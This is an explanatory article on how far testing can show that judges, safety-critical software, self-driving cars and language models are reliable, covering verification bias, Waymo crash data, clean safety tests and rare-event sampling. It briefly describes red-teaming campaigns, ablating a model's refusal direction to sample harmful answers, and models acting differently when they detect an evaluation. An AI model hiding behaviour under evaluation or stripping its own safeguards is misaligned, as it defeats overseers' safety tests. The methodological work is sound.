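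*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) used a judge to find sensitive diagnoses in text generated by medical language models. A human annotator rejected 19 of the judge's 51 positive verdicts, and 15 of those 19 were based on symptoms alone. Whether symptoms alone count as a diagnosis depends partly on the definition, and a second annotator might have decided some of these cases differently.

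Experts often disagree. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so committees choosing at random would have rejected about three-quarters of each other's picks. The committees agreed more than they would have by chance, but not enough for one's decisions to serve as a precise standard for judging the other's.

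Taking the majority label from three people removes some mistakes, but labellers, like other checks, tend to fail on the same borderline cases. Pinterest's specialists find that their judge's false positives are mostly borderline too. Testers can at least measure how often labellers disagree. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of British police logs, corrected its estimates with one reviewer's labels and acknowledges that nobody checked whether a second reviewer would have agreed.

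### Failures that nobody looks for

Reviewers with little time may check only the cases the judge flagged. They then never see the failures it missed, a problem called verification bias. Suppose the judge from the first example checks 100,000 outputs, 100 of which are failures. It flags 1,089 outputs, and the reviewers confirm 90 failures. They would report a failure rate of 0.09%, when the true rate is 0.1%, and conclude that the judge misses nothing. If the judge caught only half the failures, they would report half the true rate and still find no misses. The Stockholm head-scan study has a mild form of this problem, since nobody re-examined the scans that all five readers had passed.

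Checking a sample of unflagged cases lets a tester estimate the share of all failures that the judge misses. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a language model to find posts in which AI agents disclosed something about their owners. Human annotators confirmed 463 of 600 flagged posts and found 6 disclosures among 361 unflagged ones. The paper calls 6 ÷ 361, or 1.7%, the false negative rate, but this is the share of unflagged posts that contain a disclosure. The false negative rate is the share of all disclosures that the model misses, so it also depends on how many posts the model flags. On these figures, the model would miss about 16% of disclosures if it flagged 10% of posts, and about 68% if it flagged 1%.

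A practical plan for rare failures is to have people check every flag and a random sample of the unflagged outputs. If the sample contains no failures, the rule of three gives its size:

Unflagged outputs to check = 3 × all unflagged outputs ÷ largest tolerable number of misses

Suppose the tester wants to show with 95% confidence that at most 200 of the 100,000 outputs (0.2%) are failures. The reviewers have confirmed 90, so the target allows for up to 110 that the judge missed. The sample has to contain 3 × 98,911 ÷ 110, or about 2,700, unflagged outputs. Checking the 1,089 flagged outputs as well brings the total to about 3,800. The judge actually missed only 10 failures, so the sample has a 76% chance of containing none of them and meeting the target. If people checked 3,800 outputs at random and ignored the judge, they would meet the target only about a quarter of the time.

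One failure in the sample would represent about 37 in the whole set and raise the upper bound from 0.2% to 0.26%. A tester who expects a few misses should plan a larger sample from the start. The bound covers only these 100,000 outputs, so a claim about future outputs must also allow for random variation in the count of 90 confirmed failures.

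## Can testing establish extreme reliability?

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours looks less extreme when applied to a whole fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each fly about 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, they accumulate about 100 million hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a system at the limit would have about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in such a fleet, and that each aircraft carries many such systems.

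Other industries have similar targets. IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronics, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that work continuously, the limits and the tests needed to demonstrate them are:

| Target | Dangerous failures per hour, at most | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
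| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |
| Aviation, catastrophic failures | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion (340,000 years) |

The last column uses the rule of three and assumes one copy runs at a time. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

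### The argument of 1993

Two 1993 papers concluded that no practical amount of testing could show that complex software meets the strictest of these targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start with testing in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. They take a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or one per 10 billion hours. At that rate, ten copies running side by side would take about 114,000 years on average to produce the first failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

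Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a Bayesian route. Suppose that before the test every failure rate is equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, and about a 1% chance of failing on its next ten-hour flight. With the same prior, reaching a 95% probability that the rate is below one per billion hours again requires 3 billion failure-free hours.

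Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the testing needed to establish extreme reliability by enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs from six programs one at a time. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini show the same diminishing returns in a real command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only statistical evidence that it hasn't is another long run without failures.

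Redundancy can greatly reduce failures if the programs fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot establish this independence at the required level. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every output, and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is one system failure per 93 million hours. Without independence, the failure rate could be as high as 1% an hour. An earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson showed that separately written programs share mistakes. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure. A tester who assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

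A developer's record is also weak evidence. If all ten products made with a company's methods have been ultra-reliable, and nothing else is known about those methods, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of not being ultra-reliable.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops from over a million years to 16 months. They set this case aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. Many AI systems are closer to this case. A program that reads head scans could process years of a hospital's scans in a day, if testers had enough labelled scans.

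Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation and the judge of its results are accurate. If the real failure rate is one in a billion, even a false-flag rate of one in a million would make false failures far outnumber real ones. They deny having set a universal limit on the failure rate that testing can demonstrate, although other writers attribute to them a limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for.

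### What robotaxis have shown

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Cars twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. At 25 miles an hour, the human rate is one death per 3.7 million hours, about 270 times aviation's limit, so driving is the easier case to test.

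By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The rates and reductions that Waymo publishes imply roughly these counts:

| Crash class | Expected at human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

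The intervals assume that crashes are independent. They also treat the human rates as exact, which makes little difference because those rates come from billions of miles of driving. The counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, for which the reduction was only 48%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted 64 driverless crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The researchers had to judge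 from the crash reports which crashes a person would have reported, but the difference would disappear only if they had wrongly excluded about 140 Waymo crashes. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

The human benchmark depends on several choices. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also weights the human rates towards the streets where its cars drive most. Some adjustment for location is necessary, since the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

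Another criticism is that the average human drives an older car with fewer safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that tested this using insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the newest ones, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be a harder test, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

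Waymo has driven few miles on motorways, which its comparison leaves out, or in snow, which is rare in its cities. Its serious-injury count also leaves out crashes for which it had not obtained a police report. Adding three crashes to that count would make the reduction 90%, with an interval of about 77% to 96%.

The data show that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than human drivers on ordinary streets in these cities, but they do not show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that American drivers have had between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, so three or four deaths would be expected over Waymo's mileage. Waymo says it has too few miles to test for a difference, and it does not list fatal crashes separately. The 95% upper bound on its rate is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million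 miles if none of its three serious crashes was fatal, and 2.9 if all three were.

CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argues that proving safety across many environments will take billions of miles. This is right for deaths if the improvement is modest, since reliably testing whether a car has 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would take more than 10 billion miles. The estimate is too pessimistic for serious injuries, which are more common and show a much larger reduction.

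Researchers cannot calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports to the federal database, but it can compare only the mix of crash types.

### Safety tests of language models

Kaur asks how far a clean test, with no harmful answers, should change somebody's mind about a language model. The answer is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe:

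Likelihood ratio of a clean test = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

Here *p*ᵤ is the unsafe model's rate of harmful answers, *p*ₛ is the safe model's, and *n* is the number of independent prompts. Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. In Kaur's main examples, the safe model is half as harmful as the unsafe one. For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and even odds at the start:

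| Unsafe model's harm rate | Chance that it passes | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a model that passes is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.073 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 49% |

The same clean test is strong evidence about harms that occur once in 100 answers and nearly worthless for harms that occur once in 10,000. Kaur calls the most that a single result can shift the odds, within a given budget, the "evidential ceiling". The harm rate below which a clean test cannot shift them enough is approximately

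Boundary rate = −ln τ ÷ [*N* × (1 − *r*)]

where τ is the likelihood ratio required, *N* the largest affordable number of prompts, and *r* the safe model's harm rate divided by the unsafe one's. With 100,000 prompts and *r* = 0.5, a clean test cannot even halve the odds if the unsafe model's harm rate is below 1 in 72,000.

The required ratio depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, the odds that it is unsafe must fall to 1 to 100 before deployment is the better choice. That takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe model's harm rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

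When the safe model is half as harmful as the unsafe one, its chance of passing is about equal to the likelihood ratio. A test strict enough to cut the odds of a model being unsafe by a factor of 100 would therefore reject the safe model 99% of the time. A longer test that allows some failures helps here too, as does a method that separates the two models more sharply.

Kaur also checked the size of eight published test suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough that a model with a 1% harm rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing. None is large enough at 0.1%, which would take 2,995 prompts. Comparing two models is harder. If one has a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, the suites have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting the difference. The audit used only the number of prompts and hypothetical harm rates, so it does not rank the suites by quality.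 One of the suites contains only safe prompts and measures needless refusals.

The formula also covers red-teaming, in which experts actively try to make a model misbehave. The two harm rates become the chances that a whole campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and against a safe one. Kaur gives invented examples:

| Succeeds against an unsafe model | Succeeds against a safe model | Effect of one failed campaign on the odds |
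|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Divides them by 9 |
| 90% | 85% | Divides them by 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | None |

All three campaigns break unsafe models 90% of the time, which is the kind of figure red-teamers usually report. But if a campaign breaks safe models just as often, its failure is no evidence that a model is safe. Five failed campaigns that break safe models 85% of the time are together weaker evidence of safety than one failed campaign that breaks them 10% of the time. Matching the evidence from that one campaign with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%.

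Red-teamers can measure the first success rate by running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Developers often build such models but, according to Kaur, almost never publish the result. The second rate is harder to measure because it requires a model known to be safe. Both rates may be misleading if the model under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation.

### Adding evidence from outside the test

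The 1993 argument is strongest when the assessor knows nothing about the system beyond its test results. Engineers usually know more, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge without inventing a full prior. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the assessor states only a partial belief, and the method finds the prior consistent with that belief that gives the least favourable conclusion.

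Suppose an assessor is θ confident that a car's failure rate per mile is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most *p*, a higher rate. In the worst case, the good cars are only just good enough, with a rate of ε, and the bad ones are only just too bad, with a rate barely above *p*. After *n* miles without a failure,

Confidence = θe^(−ε*n*) ÷ [θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*)]

If an assessor begins 90% confident that a self-driving car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate Kalra and Paddock used, they need 76 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to become 95% confident that it is no higher than the human rate. An assessor who begins 50% confident needs 300 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could make the testing of self-driving cars feasible. For aviation's target, though, an assessor who begins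 90% confident that the rate is at most a tenth of the target would still need 830 million hours.

Most of that final confidence came from the prior. If a developer's simulator omits a danger that the road tests are also unlikely to include, the method will not reveal it. A single failure would also reduce the confidence to zero, because the least favourable prior would then be one in which good cars never fail. To avoid this, the assessor must also state the lowest believable failure rate.

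Mathematical proof could supply stronger prior evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof may contain a mistake, and that it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Engineers have proved some small programs correct, including the operating-system kernel seL4. Proving that a car recognises pedestrians is a different problem, because nobody can write down exactly which camera images contain one. Developers can more easily prove properties of a simple component, such as one that limits the car's speed.

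Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers should design systems for such analysis, with few interacting parts and simple ways of failing. Engineers can also design systems so that the complex software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s told designers to assume that safety-critical software fails at least once in 10,000 demands, so a stricter target required a separate safety mechanism.

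Multiplying the two mechanisms' failure rates would again assume independence. Littlewood and John Rushby found a way around this when the backup is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99% sure that the backup is fault-free. In the worst case, a faulty backup fails every time the main system does, so

P(both fail) ≤ 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1 million

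The calculation holds whether or not the main system and its backup fail on the same inputs, but it requires good evidence for the 99% and a safe action for the backup to take. A reactor can shut down and a car can usually stop, but an aeroplane in flight cannot safely do either.

### Learning from deployment

Staged deployment uses real operation as the test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version that bases each stage's length on how long the system is likely to keep running without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a system with a million failure-free hours a 99% chance of running another 10,000 without a failure. The operator can allow that much use, check the results and then allow slightly more.

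The chance of reaching two million hours without a failure is still only one half, however many stages there are. Staging limits how much harm occurs before somebody can react, which helps only if the operator notices the first failure, can tolerate its consequences and is willing to stop. Each stage must also resemble the one before it, and a stage that adds a new city or a new type of user may not. Waymo's record fits the 1993 argument in that most of the evidence about serious injuries came from cars already in public service.

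All these calculations also assume that the system stays the same. Waymo combines crashes from all its software releases because dividing them by release would leave too few to analyse. Littlewood and Strigini accept that small, well-understood changes can preserve confidence in a mechanical design, but they report that engineers working on large programs can reach a point where a repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Some versions of conservative Bayesian inference carry evidence over from one release to the next, but using them requires a reason to believe that the new release is an improvement.

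That belief can be wrong even when the change is a safety fix. In November 2026, American regulators began examining whether a Waymo update had fixed a fault that let its cars pass stopped school buses. Most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had updated every affected car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The number of incidents alone does not show that the rate rose, since the fleet was growing. The fault would appear in crash statistics only if a car hit somebody.

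A company can instead test each release from scratch, if its fleet drives enough miles. Waymo (2026) had just over 220 million driverless miles at the end of March, so it added about 50 million in the next three months. About 14 million miles without a serious crash would show with 95% confidence that a new release has a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers. At Waymo's pace, that would take under four weeks. The same test for deaths would take about 16 months without one, and every car would have to run the same software throughout.

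## Sampling where failures are common and correcting for it

A developer with a simulator can concentrate tests on conditions where failures are more likely, such as wet roads at night or requests that a chatbot often handles badly, instead of waiting for them to come up by chance. The developer can then calculate from the results how often the system would fail in normal use. This sometimes cuts the number of trials needed a hundredfold, but it can also produce an estimate that looks precise and is badly wrong.

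### The cost of waiting for failures

Dividing the standard error of a failure rate estimated from *n* random cases, √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*], by *p* gives the error relative to the rate itself:

Relative standard error = √[(1 − *p*) ÷ *np*] ≈ 1 ÷ √(*np*)

Estimating a failure probability *p* with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, and so about 100/*p* trials. If *p* is 1 in a million, that is 100 million trials, whereas the rule of three requires only 3 million failure-free trials to show that *p* is no higher than 1 in a million.

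*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) simulated a self-driving car at an intersection in four scenarios. In the scenario with the rarest failures, 707 million simulations produced 1,028 failures, a rate of 1.45 per million. The four scenarios together took three weeks on a computer cluster, even though the researchers had chosen the level of sensor noise to keep failures reasonably frequent.

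### Weighting the results back

Let P(*x*) be the probability of case *x* in the operating distribution, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if not. The failure probability is the sum over all cases

*p* = Σ P(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

Suppose the tester draws cases from another distribution, Q. Multiplying and dividing by Q(*x*) changes nothing:

*p* = Σ Q(*x*) × [P(*x*) ÷ Q(*x*)] × *f*(*x*)

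The right-hand side is an average over cases drawn from Q, in which each failure counts with a weight of P(*x*) ÷ Q(*x*). The tester can therefore draw *n* cases from Q and compute

Estimate = sum of the weights of the failed cases ÷ *n*

This is importance sampling. Over repeated tests the estimate averages exactly *p*, provided that Q gives some chance to every case that can fail.

Suppose 1% of the scenes that a car meets are wet nights, and its pedestrian detector fails in 2% of them. In all other scenes it fails once in 100,000. The failure probability is 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or 0.00021, and estimating it directly to within 10% would take about 476,000 scenes. The tester instead draws 20,000 scenes, half of them wet nights:

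| | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Expected failures | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet nights | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 200 | 0.00020 |
| Other scenes | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

Without the weights, the tester would report a failure rate of 1%, which is 48 times too high. The weighted estimate is right on average and has a relative standard error of 16%. Direct sampling would need about nine times as many scenes to reach the same standard error.

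### How the weights go wrong

In nine out of ten such tests, the detector doesn't fail in any of the ordinary scenes. The tester then sees about 200 failures with identical weights and calculates a standard error of 7%, less than half the true figure. In most of the remaining tests, the detector fails in one ordinary scene, which raises the estimate by about half.

Sampling wet nights even more heavily makes this worse. If wet nights make up 99% of the test, only 200 of the 20,000 scenes are ordinary, and each ordinary scene has a weight of 99. About 499 in 500 such tests give an estimate near 0.0002, which is slightly low. About 1 in 500 includes an ordinary failure, which makes the estimate about 25 times too high.

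The main danger is that the tester misjudges where the failures are. Suppose the detector fails in one ordinary scene in 1,000, so that the true failure probability is 0.0012. The test with 99% wet nights would have an 82% chance of finding no failures in ordinary scenes. Its estimate would then be 0.0002, a sixth of the true rate, with an apparent standard error of only 5%.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn against using the sample variance to judge whether an estimate has converged. They prove that, under conditions that often hold, the necessary sample size is roughly e^L, where L is the average of ln[P(*x* given a failure) ÷ Q(*x*)] over the failures that occur in use. In the original example, e^L is about 4,800 for direct sampling and 120 for the half-and-half test. These figures are only orders of magnitude and don't give the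 sample size needed for a 10% error. A tester also cannot calculate L without already knowing which cases fail.

A partial remedy, called a defensive mixture, is to keep drawing some cases from the operating distribution. If these make up a share 1 − α of the test, no weight can exceed 1 ÷ (1 − α), so drawing half the cases this way keeps every weight at or below 2. This limits how much one surprising failure can distort the estimate, but the test may still miss such failures.

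Testers often check their weights by computing an effective sample size:

Effective sample size = (sum of all weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

The effective sample size equals *n* when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) warns that a low value indicates a problem, but a high value does not show that the estimate is good. One reason, given in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018), is that the formula ignores the quantity being estimated. For example, the half-and-half test has an effective sample size of about 10,200, while drawing 20,000 scenes directly would give 20,000 but a far less precise estimate.

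The formula also cannot detect a region that the test never visited. In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) built a sampler for a distribution with eight separate clusters. The sampler reproduced one cluster perfectly and never drew from the other seven. Its effective sample size was 99% of the maximum, even though it missed 87% of the probability. Searching for missing clusters from many starting points can reveal such a gap with little computation, but Xu proves that no finite search of this kind can guarantee that nothing is missing.

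### Learning where the failures are

The driving example assumed that the tester knew wet nights were dangerous. The cross-entropy method learns this from the failures themselves. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied it to three small language models and nine school maths problems. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy. Each problem was a template with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions. In one, a juggler has a certain number of balls, some fraction of them are golf balls, and some fraction of the golf balls are blue. The method works like this:

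1. Draw versions of the problem with every value equally likely, and run the model on them.
2. Collect the versions that the model gets wrong, and weight each by P(*x*) ÷ Q(*x*).
3. For each blank, calculate the weighted share of failures that contain each value.
4. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
5. After ten rounds, mix in between 10% and 50% of the original distribution as a defence.
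6. Estimate the failure rate by importance sampling from the result.

In 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the juggling problem, the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one example, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. There are 31 possible fractions, so 2/7 starts with a sampling probability of 3%. If 2/7 continued to account for the same share of failures, the method would raise this probability to 11% after one round and about 55% after ten.

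The paper highlights that its method needed up to 156 times fewer inferences than direct sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. That gain came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on one template, and the next largest was 17-fold. Across the 17 pairings of model and template with the most thorough voting and the smallest defensive mixture, the median gain was 4.6-fold.

Kim and colleagues ran each model several times on every version and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong. This voting removes occasional slips and leaves the mistakes that a model makes nearly every time, which cluster more. The gain falls from 156 with 16 votes to 1.06 with four. A company whose product answers each question once should expect a gain closer to 1.06.

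The researchers also picked the best settings from those whose intervals contained the known failure rate about 99% of the time, which a tester who does not know the rate cannot do.

Despite its title, the study did not measure five-nines reliability. The lowest nonzero failure rate it estimated was 0.017%, an accuracy of 99.98%. The method can't start learning until some failures appear, and in several pairings none did in 100,000 versions. The method did distinguish models that would look equal on an ordinary benchmark. With 16 votes on one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%.

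Failures probably don't cluster this neatly outside templates. A template lists in advance every way two questions can differ and gives each version a known probability. Nobody has such a list for customer emails. Even within the templates, clustering was weak where a model failed often. Gemini got 2.6% of the versions of one template wrong, and the method saved nothing there. The results are good evidence that small models make repeatable arithmetic mistakes, but we can't infer much from them about open-ended requests.

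### Sampling from an altered model

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can produce a failure only rarely. The elicitation probability is the chance that one randomly sampled answer to a given request shows a specified behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied this probability in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests and five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For the other four models, that share ranged from 17.9% to 99.5%.

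These figures are sensitive to mistakes by the judge, which is another language model. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce at least one flag for 63% of the requests. Olmo 3's figure of 17.9% suggests that the judge wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 of that model's harmless answers. The rate may have been higher for Llama because, as Fiedler found, a judge's error rates can differ between models.

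Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues made a less safe version of each model. They compared the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, found the direction in which the two differed most consistently, and partly removed it, which made the model refuse less often. They then sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each harmful one:

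Weight = probability of the answer under the original model ÷ its probability under the altered model

A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word), so anyone with the model's weights can calculate both numbers. An outside tester cannot do this for a model available only through a company's website.

Small differences between the models compound over a long answer. If the original model makes each token 5% more likely than the altered one does, a 200-token answer has a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. To prevent this, the researchers can use the altered model for only the first few tokens and then switch back to the original. After the switch, the two probabilities for each token are the same, so they cancel out of the weight. The researchers used the cross-entropy method to choose when to switch and how strongly to alter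 the model.

The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This check is weak for the rarest behaviour, since a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear only once on average in the direct samples. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which direct sampling cannot confirm.

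Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They ran the method with 1,024 samples on three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B. Its average estimates over five runs were off by 31%, 44% and 129%, compared with 14% to 26% for their own method. But harmful answers were not very rare in this test, occurring at rates of 0.25% to 3.8%. Five runs of direct sampling of the same size would have had relative standard errors of only 7% to 28%, so the experiment does not show that either method was worth using instead.

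Liu and colleagues also found an example of a missed failure region. They sampled toxic stories under a strict definition of toxicity, then reused the samples to estimate the rate under a broader one. The estimate from the altered model was 58% too low because the sampler had concentrated on stories that met the strict definition. A developer who changes the definition of failure may therefore have to sample again.

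The most important finding of Angell and colleagues may be how much the wording of a request matters. They had the model Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways that weren't meant to trick anybody. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. One rewording of a hateful request raised Llama's estimated probability from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. If users chose equally often among the original and its 25 rewordings, that rewording alone would bring the average to 1.1% or more. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the failure probability in use, which also depends on how people phrase their requests.

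### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Many failures happen gradually. Two cars that collide first come within 20 metres of each other, then ten, then five. Multilevel splitting, also known as subset simulation, estimates the chance of each step given the one before:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(failure given the last level before it)

If there are five steps and each has a probability of 0.1, the failure probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. In the adaptive version, the tester uses the simulation results to set the levels. The tester runs 1,000 simulations and keeps the 100 in which the cars came closest, which defines the first level. The tester then copies these 100 and continues the copies with new random events to produce 1,000 new simulations, and again keeps the closest 100.

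In the ideal case, each level adds (1 − 0.1) ÷ (1,000 × 0.1), or 0.009, to the squared relative error. Over five levels the total is 0.045, so the relative error is 21%. Reducing it to 10% takes 4,500 simulations per level, or 22,500 in total. Direct sampling would take 10 million to reach the same error.

In practice, splitting falls short of this ideal because copies of the same simulation resemble one another. It also needs a score that shows how close a run is to failure. If the car's computer crashes without warning, there are no near misses to copy.

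Unfinished answers from a language model are harder to handle, because their first words may not show how they will end. Liu and colleagues pause the model at intervals, group the unfinished answers, and divide the continuations evenly among the groups, so unusual answers get more continuations than they otherwise would. The continuations in each group share that group's weight, which keeps the estimate correct on average.

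They tested the new method on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. With 14,336 samples per run, direct sampling would find no toxic story in 84% of runs. One of the best versions of the new method found none in only 3% of runs, and its average estimate was within 4% of the reference value. But single runs varied by more than the size of the estimate, and the method was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. A version that grouped unfinished stories by how toxic they already were did worse than direct sampling. Another version, which grouped them at random, had an effective sample size five times as large as that of any other version, but 91% of its runs gave an estimate of zero.

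In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used splitting on very small models to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over input texts often found no text that triggered the rarest outputs, so it also returned zero. Their method instead searches the model's internal activations, using a fitted approximation of how those activations vary, and any error in the fit carries over to the estimate. Their method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted more, an older method that tends to overestimate sometimes did better, so safety auditors may reasonably prefer it.

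The 2026 paper *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* used 8 million generations to study outputs with an estimated probability of 1 in 100 trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling.

### Vehicles and robots in simulation

Engineers have used these methods on vehicles for longer than on language models. In a 2023 *Nature* study, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for a self-driving car. Their technique, dense reinforcement learning, learns only from the critical moments. The simulated drivers behaved normally most of the time and made a hazardous move only when it was likely to matter. Importance weights then corrected for how rarely real drivers make such moves.

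Newer work adds a guaranteed upper bound. The binomial bounds do not apply to importance sampling, because failures no longer count equally. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one that does:

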